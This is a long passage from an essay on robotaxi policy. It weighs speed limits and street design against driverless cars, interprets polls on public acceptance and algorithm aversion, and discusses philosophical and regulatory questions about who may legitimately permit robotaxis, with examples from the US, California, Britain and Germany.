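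Lowering speeds would probably reduce deaths soonest. A common rule of thumb in road safety research is that deaths change with roughly the third or fourth power of average speed, so reducing the average by 5 percent should prevent between 14 and 19 percent of deaths. In the city where human drivers kill 20 people a year, that would save three or four lives a year as soon as drivers complied. Driverless cars would save 15 a year if they did all the driving, so they would have to do between a fifth and a quarter of it to save as many.

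Street design helps get drivers to obey speed limits, because a narrow street with raised crossings slows them down whether or not the police are watching. Helsinki, a city of nearly 700,000 people, had no traffic deaths in the year to July 2025, and officials gave much of the credit to lower speed limits and redesigned streets. A city that normally has only a handful of deaths a year will sometimes have none by chance, but Helsinki's traffic deaths had been falling for decades.

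These measures also spread the benefit differently. A raised crossing protects children even in a neighbourhood where no robotaxi company expects customers. A better bus service takes people out of cars and helps those who can't afford a taxi. Neither depends on one company's software. The measures have drawbacks too, since slower traffic makes trips longer, rebuilding streets takes public money, and drivers often oppose both.

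A city can lower its speed limits and license robotaxis in the same year, so none of this is a reason to refuse a permit to a safe robotaxi company. RAND's *The Road to Zero*, a plan for ending American road deaths by 2050, combines widespread automation with slower streets and better trauma care. Lower limits and robotaxis may even help each other, since a robotaxi that keeps to the limit slows the cars behind it. They compete when a city gives up a bus lane for robotaxi pick-ups, or puts off fixing a dangerous junction because it expects software to solve the problem.

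## What public preference shows and what it can justify

Most residents of a city may not want robotaxis, even when there is good evidence that the cars would save lives. Where most residents do want them, people may still question whether that is enough to justify allowing them. People will cite polls in both cases, but polls are easy to misread because pollsters ask about three different things: whether people would ride in a driverless car, how they feel about sharing the street with one, and whether the law should allow driverless cars.

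### What people tell pollsters

Three polls from 2026 cover all of these. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) reports an online poll of 1,112 adult American citizens, conducted between 1 and 5 May. GLA's *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026) reports a poll of 1,053 Londoners that YouGov conducted for the Greater London Authority in June. Wilson's *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey* (2026) describes a poll of 1,000 people in Toronto, where Waymo began testing in October. Liaison Strategies conducted that poll by automated phone calls on 14 and 15 November.

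| | Riding | Sharing the street | Legal permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 36% have ridden or want to, 55% don't want to | 62% would feel unsafe on foot | 31% for, 51% against |
| London | 29% likely to use one | 41% name road danger as a main concern | 29% for, 42% against |
| Toronto | 15% would choose one at the same price, 71% a car with a driver | 45% expect more danger to people walking or cycling, 19% less | 36% for, 51% against |

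The questions about permission were worded slightly differently. The American question was about "allowing driverless taxis to operate in your city or town". The London question was whether people supported the cars "in principle", and respondents could choose a neutral answer. The Toronto question was about paid rides with no human driver.

Some people would allow driverless rides but wouldn't choose one themselves. In Toronto, 36 percent would allow paid driverless rides, but only 15 percent would pick one over a car with a driver if both cost $20 and arrived at the same time. So at least 21 percent would let other people use a service they wouldn't choose on those terms. When the driverless ride was $5 cheaper, the share who would pick it rose to 27 percent, which suggests that some of the reluctance is mild.

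Many polls ask only about riding in driverless cars, which is the least useful question for a regulator. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February. Pew asked, "How comfortable would you be riding in a driverless car?" Only 7 percent said extremely or very comfortable, and 71 percent said not too or not at all comfortable (Pew Research Center, 2026). Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026), in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, found that 57 percent of people across 29 countries were uncomfortable with the idea in 2024. These figures can help a company plan its sales, but they don't show whether people accept driverless cars on their roads. A woman who would never get into a robotaxi may be glad that her blind neighbour can, and a keen rider may hate meeting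 empty ones when she is on her bicycle.

The answers about sharing the street matter more here because they come closest to the position of a road user who has not consented. When YouGov asked Americans which car was safer to encounter at a crosswalk, 61 percent chose one driven by an average person and 11 percent chose a driverless one. Thirty-four percent expected more deaths and injuries if driverless cars became widespread, and 21 percent expected fewer. Since 31 percent would allow robotaxis in their town, at least a tenth of the public would allow them without expecting driverless cars to reduce deaths and injuries.

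Those beliefs conflict with Waymo's record, which shows 93 percent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers would have had. But YouGov asked about "a driverless car" without naming a company. Nobody can calculate the same figure for the other American companies, so a respondent who was thinking of Tesla wasn't obviously wrong.

A yes-or-no question also doesn't show how many people want something in between, and conditions seem to be far more popular than either outright permission or refusal. In Toronto, 64 percent supported testing with a human driver. Asked what should happen next, 35 percent would continue that testing without public driverless rides, 30 percent would try driverless rides in selected areas, 18 percent would end testing and 11 percent would go straight to an ongoing paid service. In the American poll, 71 percent wanted more regulation of driverless cars.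 In a survey of Austin, Dallas and Houston covered by FOX 4's *Poll* (2026), at least 80 percent wanted companies to report every collision to the government.

### How opinion changes with exposure

Public support for driverless cars has grown in San Francisco, which has had robotaxis longer than almost anywhere else. *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025), published by GrowSF, a local political group that favours the cars, reports a July 2025 survey of 802 voters. In it, 67 percent supported allowing fully driverless vehicles to carry passengers on the city's roads and 29 percent did not, compared with 44 and 51 percent in September 2023.

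People probably came to like robotaxis partly because they saw them every day. But voters in 2023 were also judging Cruise, which later closed, so some of the change may be relief that the worse company had gone.

In the Pew survey, 40 percent of people who had been in a driverless car were extremely or very comfortable with riding in one, compared with 5 percent of those who hadn't. This doesn't show that riding changes minds, because people who already trust the cars are more likely to try one. Even among riders, most didn't say they were extremely or very comfortable.

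Familiarity with driverless cars may not make people much more confident in their safety. Researchers at the University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 Los Angeles County residents between February and May 2026, well after Waymo had started service there. According to MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026), only 9 percent considered driverless cars safe from crashes, the lowest figure for any form of transport. The researchers couldn't tell whether people distrusted the software or the human drivers around it. More people felt safe from harassment in a driverless car (23 percent) than in an Uber or Lyft (17 percent), so the distrust was specific to crashes.

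Comparisons between cities suggest the opposite. In the Texas survey, 36 percent of people in Austin called the cars safe, compared with 25 percent in Dallas and 22 percent in Houston, where Waymo's service is newer. In a study that InsideEVs covered, about 30 percent of parents living in Waymo's service areas would let their children ride in a robotaxi, compared with 12 percent of parents elsewhere. But cities differ in other ways, and Waymo may choose cities where it expects to be welcome.

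*Public acceptance and perception of autonomous vehicles* (Othman, 2021) describes a study of Twitter posts in the three days before and after news of a 2019 crash. Almost half of the positive sentiment disappeared, while negative sentiment hardly changed. Enthusiasts had gone quiet, but three days is too short to tell whether they had turned against the cars.

### How safe people want the cars to be

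Polls don't show how safe a driverless car would have to be before people accepted it. Peng Liu and colleagues tried to measure this in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), a survey of 499 people in China. Each person judged whether various levels of traffic risk were acceptable for one kind of car, either human-driven or self-driving. The researchers then plotted, for each kind, how the share of people who accepted a risk fell as the risk rose. If half the respondents accepted 1 death a year per 10,000 people from human drivers, for example, but only 1 per 45,000 from software, people would be requiring software to be 4.5 times as safe as human drivers.

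Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerable. Half the respondents would find them broadly acceptable only if they carried about a hundredth of the current traffic risk.

Waymo's rate of injury crashes is between a fifth and a sixth of the human rate, and its rate of serious crashes is about a twentieth. On those measures it would meet the tolerable standard but not the stricter one. It hasn't driven far enough for anyone to know how its death rate compares with the human rate.

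In *How safe is safe enough?* (2021), Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan reported three studies of consumers, with 4,566 participants in total and methods registered in advance. People were reluctant to switch to driverless cars unless the cars met extremely high, perhaps unrealistic, safety standards. The biases that seemed to cause this reluctance were hard to change. The researchers concluded that advocates may be mistaken to emphasize safety so much, since a car that is merely much safer than the average driver won't persuade many people.

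People lose nothing by giving answers like these. When asked to name an acceptable level of danger, they have a reason to name a low one and no reason to think about who will die before cars meet that standard. Most people who pay for a Waymo ride have probably never asked whether the car is four times or a hundred times as safe as they are. They are a self-selected group, so their behaviour doesn't refute the surveys, but it suggests that people may accept less safety when a ride is available than they demand in a survey.

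### Why people ask more of software

Shariff and colleagues blame two biases. One is that people think they drive better than average. In a 1981 study, the psychologist Ola Svenson asked American and Swedish students to compare how safely they drove with the rest of their group. 88 percent of the Americans and 77 percent of the Swedes placed themselves in the safer half. Slotkin argues that we therefore compare new technology with an idealised version of ourselves.

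Most drivers can be safer than average, but 88 percent of a group can't be in its safer half, so at least some of Svenson's students were wrong about themselves.

YouGov's results suggest that people's confidence in their own driving explains only a little of their distrust of driverless cars. Asked to compare a driverless car with "a car driven by you", 72 percent thought their own driving was safer. When the comparison was with a car driven by an average person, 65 percent still thought the person was safer. Confidence in their own driving can account for the 7-point difference, but not for the 65 percent. It also can't explain how people feel as pedestrians, since someone crossing the road isn't driving either car.

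The other bias, algorithm aversion, is a tendency to judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a person's. Liu and colleagues tested this in *Machines versus humans* (2019), five experiments in which 1,267 participants read short accounts of crashes. Participants rated crashes involving self-driving cars as more severe, whether someone was injured or killed and regardless of who caused the crash. The researchers traced this to feelings people already had about self-driving cars.

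In *Perceived Safety and Comfort of Pedestrian Interactions with Self-driving Vehicles*, Gill, Bigazzi and colleagues (2023) found a much smaller effect when people watched ordinary driving. They showed 1,133 residents of British Columbia eight video clips of cars meeting pedestrians at crossings. A person was driving in every clip, but the researchers told each participant that half of the cars, which they chose at random, were self-driving. Since the driving was the same, any difference in how safe the encounters seemed must have come from the self-driving label.

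The label made the encounters seem less safe to 41 percent of participants and safer to 34 percent, with little effect on the rest. The average bias against self-driving cars was small. Far more people object to driverless cars in polls than seem to mind one when they watch it behave normally. The researchers estimate that a self-driving car would need to leave an extra 3.7 seconds at a crossing to make up for the bias of 85 percent of the population.

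People aren't always biased when they treat a robotaxi's mistake as more serious than a similar mistake by a tired commuter. A fault in one car is likely to be in thousands of others, while one person's lapse is little evidence of how the next driver will behave. A company also profits from every robotaxi trip. These reasons don't, however, justify rating the same broken leg as more severe because a robotaxi caused it.

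### The death of KitKat

In October 2025, a Waymo ran over and killed KitKat, a cat well known to people on 16th Street in San Francisco. In response, some people demanded that Waymo's cars be taken off the road, and a city supervisor called for letting voters in each county decide whether to allow them. A column in Semafor argued that people would have been much less outraged if a human driver had hit the cat.

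That is very likely true, because human drivers often kill cats and hardly anyone hears about it. But this case is a poor example of pure prejudice against machines. People at first thought KitKat had darted under the car as it pulled away. Gazetteer SF, drawing on reporting by Mission Local, described video that showed him beside the front tyre for nearly 30 seconds while a person crouched by the car and tried to coax him out. Most human drivers would have noticed the person next to their wheel and waited.

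Some of the anger was about the death of a much-loved animal, some about a company whose account seemed not to match the video, and some about a failure that could seriously harm a toddler beside the wheel. A regulator should take this last concern seriously and ask whether the cars can detect something small beside them before they move off, but should not treat the size of the outrage as a measure of how dangerous the cars are.

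The outrage also doesn't seem to have turned the city against self-driving cars. In a 2026 San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 registered voters, which Mass Transit republished, 42 percent called them a good thing, 18 percent reacted negatively and 39 percent had mixed feelings. The poll also followed the December 2025 power cut, when hundreds of Waymos stalled. A human death that the software clearly caused would test public support much more.

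### Approving of cars they wouldn't buy

People can also approve of a car that they would be reluctant to buy. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan ran six online surveys with a total of 1,928 Americans. In one, 76 percent thought it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Other participants imagined themselves in the car with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy it, from 0 to 100. The median rating was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them to save more people.

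Participants' median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 21 if the government required the cars to minimise total deaths, compared with 59 without that requirement. The researchers warned that this rule could lead to more deaths by discouraging people from buying a safer technology.

The scenarios are improbable ones in which somebody is certain to die, and Krügel and Uhl later found that people were more willing to share risk when collisions were only possible. The dilemma is also weaker for robotaxis, because the company chooses one setting for the whole fleet and a rider can't shop for a car that favors its passengers more. It still matters for polling, because the same person wants cars in general to protect the greatest number but her own car to protect her family. A pollster who asks her as a citizen will get a different answer from one who asks her as a customer, and a regulator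 can't decide which answer to use by running another poll.

### Four ways a preference might count

Suppose a reliable poll finds that 80 percent of a city's residents favour robotaxis. Someone who says this justifies allowing the cars could mean that they would be good for people, that people can reasonably accept them, that the public has authorised them, or that nobody has a right to complain. The poll supports some of these claims much more strongly than others.

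**Evidence of welfare.** People usually know more about their own lives than a regulator does, so their preferences are decent evidence of what is good for them. If residents want a cheap ride home at 2 a.m., having one would probably benefit them. But preferences are poor evidence on questions people haven't been able to check, such as how often robotaxis crash. A poll result also mixes benefits to the respondent with hopes for everybody else. In the GrowSF survey, 30 percent of supporters said the cars were safer than human driving, while others mentioned dependable service or convenience.

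Fear reduces people's welfare even when it is mistaken. But adding up many people's daily unease until it outweighs a death would repeat the mistake of leaving Jones in pain so that viewers can keep watching the World Cup. Although the fear is a weak reason to let people die, it is a good reason to make the cars predictable at crossings.

A contractualist judges a policy by the strength of each person's complaint against it, which a poll of support doesn't measure. People may put up with a burden they could reasonably reject, perhaps because they think objecting is pointless, or they may reject a burden that is fair. So even 99 percent support wouldn't show that the remaining 1 percent could reasonably accept the policy.

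Polls can still help a regulator decide where to look for serious complaints. Disabled Londoners were more worried than others about how the cars would respond to unexpected situations. Gill and colleagues found that people with less access to a car were keener to keep self-driving vehicles out of pedestrian areas. Either group may know about a danger that engineers have missed. Using polls this way is sound as long as the regulator considers the reasons behind the answers and doesn't just count them.

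If a public body has the right to decide and follows a fair procedure, its vote can make a policy binding even on people who voted against it. A poll can't do this, because a pollster has no right to decide. The people who answer a poll may also have thought about the question for only ten seconds, haven't heard the other side, and know that nothing will happen as a result. In Cincinnati in 1923, about three times as many people signed petitions to limit the speed of cars as later voted for the limit. If the city had acted on the petitions alone, it might have imposed a limit that most voters didn't support.

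Majority support authorises robotaxis only when it is expressed through a proper decision. Until then, it gives elected officials a reason to put the question on the agenda.

Public support for driverless cars can't waive the claim of someone who hasn't agreed to the risk. A boxer waives her own claim against being punched by entering the ring, but she can't waive a spectator's, and neither can the rest of the audience, however many of them there are. Parents can decide some things for their own children, so a mother in a Waymo service area may let her son ride, but she can't accept a danger on behalf of the boy next door. Treating public preference as a waiver of other people's claims is the only use of it that fails completely. It may also be the easiest mistake to make, because "the public has accepted the risk" sounds as if each member of the public had done so.

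A public decision can still override somebody's claim for good enough reasons but, as Hansson pointed out, overriding a claim doesn't cancel it. A city would owe a cyclist nothing for the added danger if she had waived her claim, but it may owe her something if it overrode that claim.

### Two majorities of 80 percent

In the city of a million people described earlier, human drivers kill 20 people a year and driverless cars would kill 5. The risk is spread evenly, and 80 percent of residents support the cars. Supporters would accept the same risk they impose on the 200,000 opponents, and everyone would become safer by the same amount. Nobody would need to waive any right, because nobody's risk would go up. If the city council voted for the cars, an opponent could object that she was outvoted, but she could not say that anyone had sacrificed her.

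The support of 80 percent matters more if the cars are slightly more dangerous than human drivers but halve the cost of getting around. Suppose deaths rise from 20 to 25 a year, raising everyone's annual risk by 5 in a million. Whether cheaper travel is worth that risk depends partly on what people value, and those who would get both the risk and the savings are good judges of it. Cities make similar choices when they set speed limits above walking pace. Opponents still have a complaint, especially those who never travel by car, and the city should hear it before voting. But a majority that bears the same risk as everyone else has some standing to ask others to share it.

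Suppose 800,000 residents travel by car and 200,000 only on foot or by bicycle. Ten people in each group die every year. Driverless cars would reduce deaths among car users from 10 to 2 and increase deaths among pedestrians and cyclists from 10 to 14.

| | Yearly risk with human drivers | Yearly risk with driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| 800,000 car users | 12.5 in a million | 2.5 in a million |
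| 200,000 others | 50 in a million | 70 in a million |

If every car user supports driverless cars and everybody else opposes them, the poll again shows 80 percent support. Here the figure measures only how many people would gain. It isn't evidence that the cars are good for pedestrians, and it can't show that pedestrians could reasonably accept them. Pedestrians already face four times the risk that car users do, and would face 28 times the risk so that car users could be safer still.

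The fall in total deaths from 20 to 16 is a real argument for the cars, but it would be just as strong if only 30 percent supported them. A vote by the car users may have some authority, since majorities often impose burdens on minorities through taxes and building rules. It has much less authority when the burden is a greater chance of being killed and the voters don't bear it. The council should first look for conditions, such as lower speeds near cyclists, that would keep most of the gain without the four extra deaths.

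Citywide support of 80 percent could mean 80 percent support among both car users and everyone else. If car users make up 80 percent of the population, it could also mean 95 percent support among them and 20 percent among everyone else (0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 20 = 80). Pollsters could find out which is true by asking people how they usually travel and publishing the results for each group. YouGov and the GLA publish breakdowns by characteristics such as age, sex and ethnicity, but not by whether someone mostly drives, walks or cycles.

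### A majority against a car that would save lives

The position in much of America and in Toronto is closer to the opposite. Suppose the cars would cut deaths from 20 to 5 and make everyone safer, but 51 percent of residents oppose them.

If most opponents object because they wrongly think the cars are more dangerous than human drivers, their opposition is weak evidence about welfare, just as mistaken support would be. Correcting the mistake may not win them over, because they may have other objections that don't depend on crash rates. In the American poll, 59 percent named job losses for human drivers as a disadvantage of driverless taxis, and in London a quarter chose job losses as one of their main concerns. People can also know the safety figures and still not want a few companies to run their city's transport.

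The point about waivers also applies to this majority. If the city refuses the cars, fifteen people a year will die, and the 51 percent can't accept those deaths on their behalf. Some of the fifteen would probably have voted for the cars. They are easy to overlook because nobody can say in advance who they will be.

Still, a city that refuses the cars is failing to adopt a protection for the fifteen, as voters do when they reject fluoride in the water or lower speed limits. That is different from letting in a car that endangers cyclists. Most of us think voters are entitled to make some mistakes of this kind, even deadly ones, because the alternative is to let officials impose whatever they think is good for us. So the city could have the authority to refuse even if refusing is wrong.

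How wrong it is for a city to refuse robotaxis depends partly on what else it does. If it refuses them but rebuilds its most dangerous junctions, it may save as many people in a way that residents prefer. If it refuses them and does nothing else, its officials ought to keep trying to persuade the public. They could publish crash figures for each type of road user, or begin with a service limited to a small area, which had nearly three times as much support in Toronto as a full service. They shouldn't bring in the cars quietly and hope that people get used to them, even though the polls from San Francisco suggest that this might work.

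### Himmelreich's objection and the democratic reply

In *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy* (2020), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that majority opinion can't settle questions like these. He starts with left turns across oncoming traffic. Each turn carries a tiny risk, but over a fleet the risks add up to a significant number of injuries. The cars could avoid left turns by driving around the block, but this would make trips longer. Somebody has to decide how much extra travel time the added safety is worth, and one way would be to survey the public and program the cars accordingly.

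Himmelreich gives three reasons against doing that. First, people's preferences can be unfair: drivers may be more or less likely to yield at a crosswalk depending on the pedestrian's race, age or sex, and nobody should build that habit into a fleet. Second, surveys reveal disagreements without showing how to resolve them, and people disagree about that too. Third, people are partly self-interested, as the social dilemma study found, so we need to know how far a policy may force them to do what they think is right. We can't use the majority's opinion to decide whether its approval is enough to force everyone to comply.

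He doesn't want philosophers to decide instead. He thinks that even if one moral theory were correct, we shouldn't rush to impose it, because people often disagree for good reasons and should have some freedom to make their own mistakes. He would rather ask who has legitimate authority over a decision. He wants companies to open decisions about people's safety to government regulation or public participation.

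He suggests letting passengers set some of the driving parameters, out of respect for their autonomy. That's fine for the temperature or the route, but it seems wrong for settings that affect other people on the road. A passenger who chooses quicker turns through smaller gaps is also choosing the risk to an oncoming motorcyclist, who has no say in it.

A supporter of democracy can accept most of this and still object that somebody has to decide. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that people disagree about rights just as sincerely as they disagree about taxes. If we take a question away from the majority because it concerns rights, a court or a panel of experts will answer it, and their members disagree too. A divided court settles the matter by counting its judges' votes, and Waldron thinks it shows more respect to count everybody's vote than to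 count those of nine judges.

This is a strong reply to anyone who would use Himmelreich's argument to take the decision away from voters, but a weaker defence of polls. Waldron was defending decisions by elected legislatures after open debate, where a majority has to listen to the people it outvotes and face them again at the next election. An unfair preference that is easy to express in an anonymous survey can be much harder to defend aloud in a council chamber with a wheelchair user present.

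The reply also assumes that people who lose one vote have a fair chance of winning another. Children can't vote, and people who travel only on foot may always be a minority in a car-dependent city. Himmelreich's worry still applies to both groups even when the procedure is democratic, and they have the best case for protections that an ordinary majority can't remove.

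## Who may decide, and by what procedure

A cyclist who loses a fair vote on robotaxis may still think the result is wrong. But if the decision is legitimate, she has a reason to accept its authority and fight it at the next election instead of putting traffic cones on the cars' bonnets, as some San Franciscans did in 2023. A good outcome alone doesn't give her that reason. A company that secretly sent out driverless cars at night might cut road deaths, but residents could fairly ask who gave it the right to decide for them.

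### What legitimacy could require

A public body needs the power to decide, normally granted by a legislature. Without such a body, the decision falls to whoever acts first, and in states with no statute on driverless cars, that is the company. Passing a statute can take years, but an agency that already has powers over roads or taxis could issue temporary permits in the meantime.

The people exposed to the risk should get a hearing, partly because they know things that engineers don't. A firefighter knows which streets an engine needs, and a blind pedestrian knows what it is like to cross in front of a car she can't hear. The hearing also has to come early enough to affect the design. In *Ethics and Self-driving Cars*, Santoni de Sio (2016) wants engineers, officials and other affected people to work together while design options are still open. Opponents can use hearings to stall, so a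 regulator needs a deadline for closing them.

The regulator should then give reasons that people can assess. Few residents could check a company's software, but most could judge an independent auditor's finding that pedestrian injuries had fallen by a certain amount. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) asked 84 people in Britain which evidence of safety they would trust most. Thirty-five chose independent certification or audits, and 16 chose real-world figures on crashes and injuries. Participants in the workshops distrusted information straight from manufacturers. An audit takes time, though much of it can happen while the company is still testing.

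Nobody can check those reasons without published data. Federal crash reports still leave out mileage, although California requires regular trip data from companies that carry passengers. A fuller reporting requirement would cover the monthly mileage that Teoh and colleagues want, along with delays to emergency vehicles and major software changes. Issues in Science and Technology's *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars* credits part of the great improvement in air safety to the lessons that investigators draw from each crash. Companies can reasonably protect their designs, but a mileage total reveals little about how a car works. Companies already collect most of these figures, so having to publish them should cause very little delay.

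Equal standing means a person's interests count the same whether or not she rides, votes or can afford a lobbyist. But a robotaxi company can send lawyers to every meeting, while someone who walks to work may be able to spare only one evening. A regulator could pay for an independent advocate for pedestrians and disabled people. This would cost money but needn't take extra time.

Finally, there should be a way to reverse the decision. People on the losing side have more reason to accept a result that new evidence could change. Permits may also come sooner, since a regulator who can withdraw one in a day has less reason to delay granting it.

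Critics still think that procedure leads to more deaths. Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, blames an industry that profits from road injuries for delaying safer cars. Steven Greenhut, in the R Street Institute's *Robotaxis Make Headway in California* (2026), calls the state's permitting notoriously slow.

The number of lives lost to a delay depends on what is delayed. In the imaginary city where driverless cars would eventually save 15 people a year, suppose a hearing pushes back every stage of the fleet's growth by three months. However fast the fleet grows, the city eventually loses three months of the full benefit, or about four lives. But if the hearing takes place while a small service is already running, and the company then grows on its original schedule, the hearing leads to no extra deaths. If the hearing only delays a service doing 1 percent of the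 city's driving, a three-month delay would lose about 0.04 lives. These estimates assume that the cars are as safe as the city expects, which the hearing is partly meant to check.

### Brändle and Schmidt's proposal

Giving reasons is harder when citizens disagree about morality. A regulator can't expect a Kantian to accept robotaxis on the grounds that they maximise happiness. *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason* (Brändle and Schmidt, 2021) draws on the American political philosopher John Rawls, who thought that free people who reason carefully will still hold different religions and moral philosophies. He called this reasonable pluralism. Because driverless cars affect rights to life and bodily safety, Brändle and Schmidt argue that the rules for them must be justified by public reason, meaning reasons that citizens with different moral outlooks can all accept.

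They are trying to combine two views. Himmelreich treats the rules for driverless cars as a political choice among people who disagree. The philosopher Geoff Keeling objects that a community could choose immoral rules, so its acceptance can't be enough. Brändle and Schmidt agree that the rules need a moral justification, but think it should start from moral commitments that citizens already share. Their method has four steps:

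1. Find out what reasonable citizens agree on, even if they agree for different reasons. Rawls called this an overlapping consensus. Researchers can look for it in surveys, existing law and people's reactions to thought experiments.
2. Collect all the shared commitments that bear on the question and try to fit them together. Some will conflict, such as a right to get around and the belief that nobody may impose a serious health risk on somebody else.
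3. Revise the commitments until they fit. None is immune to revision, and different revisions lead to different possible systems.
4. Choose the system that is most plausible as a whole. A rule is justified if it belongs to that system, though new arguments or experience can reopen the question.

A driverless car could change its path to lower the risk of hitting a cyclist, even though this makes it more likely to hit an object. One reason to do so is that the cyclist would probably suffer worse injuries than the car's user. Another is that the user created the danger by travelling in something fast and heavy. A utilitarian could accept the first reason and a Kantian the second, so both could support giving the cyclist more room.

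The method is less helpful for deciding how much room is right. Citizens also want an efficient transport system, and many think that killing is worse than letting die. Brändle and Schmidt accept that people who share a commitment can give it different weights. In the earlier example of three software settings, shared commitments would probably rule out the one that led to the deaths of two car users without saving any cyclists, but reasonable people could still disagree about the other two.

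How far the method gets also depends on how much citizens agree. If they agree on a lot, a country could write detailed rules about which risks a car may impose on its riders and on everyone else. One rule might require a car facing a near-certain crash to keep its direction unless swerving would significantly reduce the risk to the person in the most danger. If citizens agree on little, the country could, as a stopgap, apply roughly the same rules to driverless cars as to human drivers and settle the rest by majority vote.

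Brändle and Schmidt find the stopgap unsatisfying because traffic law relies on human abilities that are hard to code, such as anticipating what others will do. The stopgap would also waste a chance to give software better rules than people can follow. Britain's "careful and competent" driver standard looks rather like this stopgap, although British law also requires that the cars make the roads safer.

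Either kind of consensus could lead to a ban. Citizens who share little might fail to agree on what counts as an adequate human driver, choose caution because they are unsure whether driverless cars are permissible, or find that their values can't be reconciled. Citizens who share a lot might agree on a duty that the cars violate, or agree on the right values but learn that engineers can't guarantee that software trained on data will follow them. Brändle and Schmidt don't say whether any country should refuse the cars, and think the question has had too little attention.

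A precautionary ban on driverless cars has the same problem as a veto for lack of consent, because citizens may find it no easier to agree on how to justify the risks of human drivers.

Brändle and Schmidt offer two reasons for requiring people to use public reason. They think that rules based on shared convictions last longer than a bargain that may collapse when power shifts, and that citizens are politically free only if they can see the rules as ones they would choose on reflection. Andersson, in *Autonomy, Community, and the Justification of Public Reason*, criticises another philosopher's defence of public reason that also appeals to political autonomy. He argues that in realistic circumstances this value will often count against public reason. This could happen if many citizens wanted to argue about robotaxis on religious grounds, since they wouldn't choose a rule that excludes religious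 arguments.

### Voting and expertise as alternatives

On a simpler view, close to Waldron's, a fair vote is enough, because people disagree about which reasons are reasonable as well as about cars. A majority could then allow robotaxis for reasons that a Kantian rejects, as long as the Kantian had the same chance as everyone else to argue and vote. Voting also produces an answer when shared reasons don't settle the question, which is why Brändle and Schmidt's stopgap depends on it.

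A vote can't settle who should be allowed to vote in it, which political theorists call the boundary problem. If only San Franciscans vote on robotaxis, a woman from Oakland who cycles in San Francisco every day has no say, but if all Californians vote, people in counties with no robotaxis help decide whether she shares the road with the cars.

Some would leave the decision to expert regulators. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is legitimate when following it helps people act on the reasons they already have better than their own judgement would. A pedestrian who wants to know whether robotaxis are dangerous would probably do better to trust a competent safety agency than videos of crashes. The philosopher David Estlund replied to such arguments that being right doesn't give someone authority over others.

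Both points seem right if we divide the decision. An expert can estimate that slower robotaxis would save two cyclists a year and add four minutes to each trip, but has no special knowledge of whether the cyclists' safety is worth the time. It makes sense for an elected body to set the aims and the limits on who may bear more risk, and for an agency to judge whether a company meets them. The agency should publish its reasons, because its staff may have worked for the companies they regulate or may hope to.

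### How governments decide in practice

| | Who decides | Who gets a hearing | How people can challenge the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal vehicle rules | The road safety regulator, NHTSA, under laws from Congress | Anyone, through written comments | Ask a federal appeals court to review a new standard |
| California | Two state agencies | Anyone, through comments; cities and unions can file formal protests | Ask the utilities commission for a rehearing, then go to court |
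| New York | The state legislature, with city officials controlling tests in New York City | Whoever reaches the legislators | Mainly through elections |
| Great Britain | Ministers, with the consent of the local taxi licensing authority | Emergency services and traffic authorities | Ask a court whether the decision was lawful |
| Germany | A federal agency for the vehicle, a state authority for the area | The municipalities affected | Go to an administrative court, if one's own rights are at stake |

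#### The United States

In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicles, while states license drivers and write traffic law. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards, and NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a defect. Those standards have included little about how software should drive. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was working on requirements for how driverless cars behave.

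Congress could also move power away from the states. In 2017 the House passed a bill that would have stopped states from regulating how driverless cars perform, but the Senate never passed it. House members proposed a similar limit in the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026. A narrower bill, the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, would set national standards to keep driverless cars from getting in the way of emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

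Many states have taken power over driverless cars away from their cities. Texas has barred cities from regulating them since 2017, which helps explain why the Austin school district could only ask Waymo to keep its cars away while children were boarding buses. States are now writing rules for driverless trucks too. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes public wariness and lawsuits as the trucks move from testing to regular use.

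#### California

In California, two state agencies issue permits for driverless cars, and cities cannot grant or refuse them. The Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether a company may run cars without a driver, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether it may carry passengers. The governor appoints the commission's five members.

In August 2023, after hours of public comment, the commission voted 3–1 to let Cruise and Waymo sell rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city's fire and transport departments had objected. One of the three commissioners in favour had previously worked as a lawyer for Cruise. The public got a hearing but had some reason to doubt that everyone had equal standing. San Francisco later challenged Waymo's approval in court, but Waymo continued to operate its cars.

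Later decisions were less visible. In March 2024 the commission's staff approved Waymo's expansion to Los Angeles and the peninsula south of San Francisco, over protests from Los Angeles's transport department and San Mateo County. Residents can comment online on the commission's proposed decisions, but only if they know about them. CPUC's *New Filings* (2026), the commission's list for one week in November, includes electricity forecasts, wildfire costs, gas storage and water rates, so someone worried about a robotaxi outside a school might not think to look there.

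Local officials have asked for more power to regulate driverless cars. KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles* describes them joining ride-hail drivers to ask the commission to hand regulation to local leaders. Murga (2026) reports in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* that San Diego transport officials renewed the demand in November 2026 after an incident at a trolley station. San Francisco's leaders have bypassed the state and backed the federal bill on emergency crews. DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*, traces public scrutiny in the city to traffic jams on the Fourth of July and malfunctions during a power cut.

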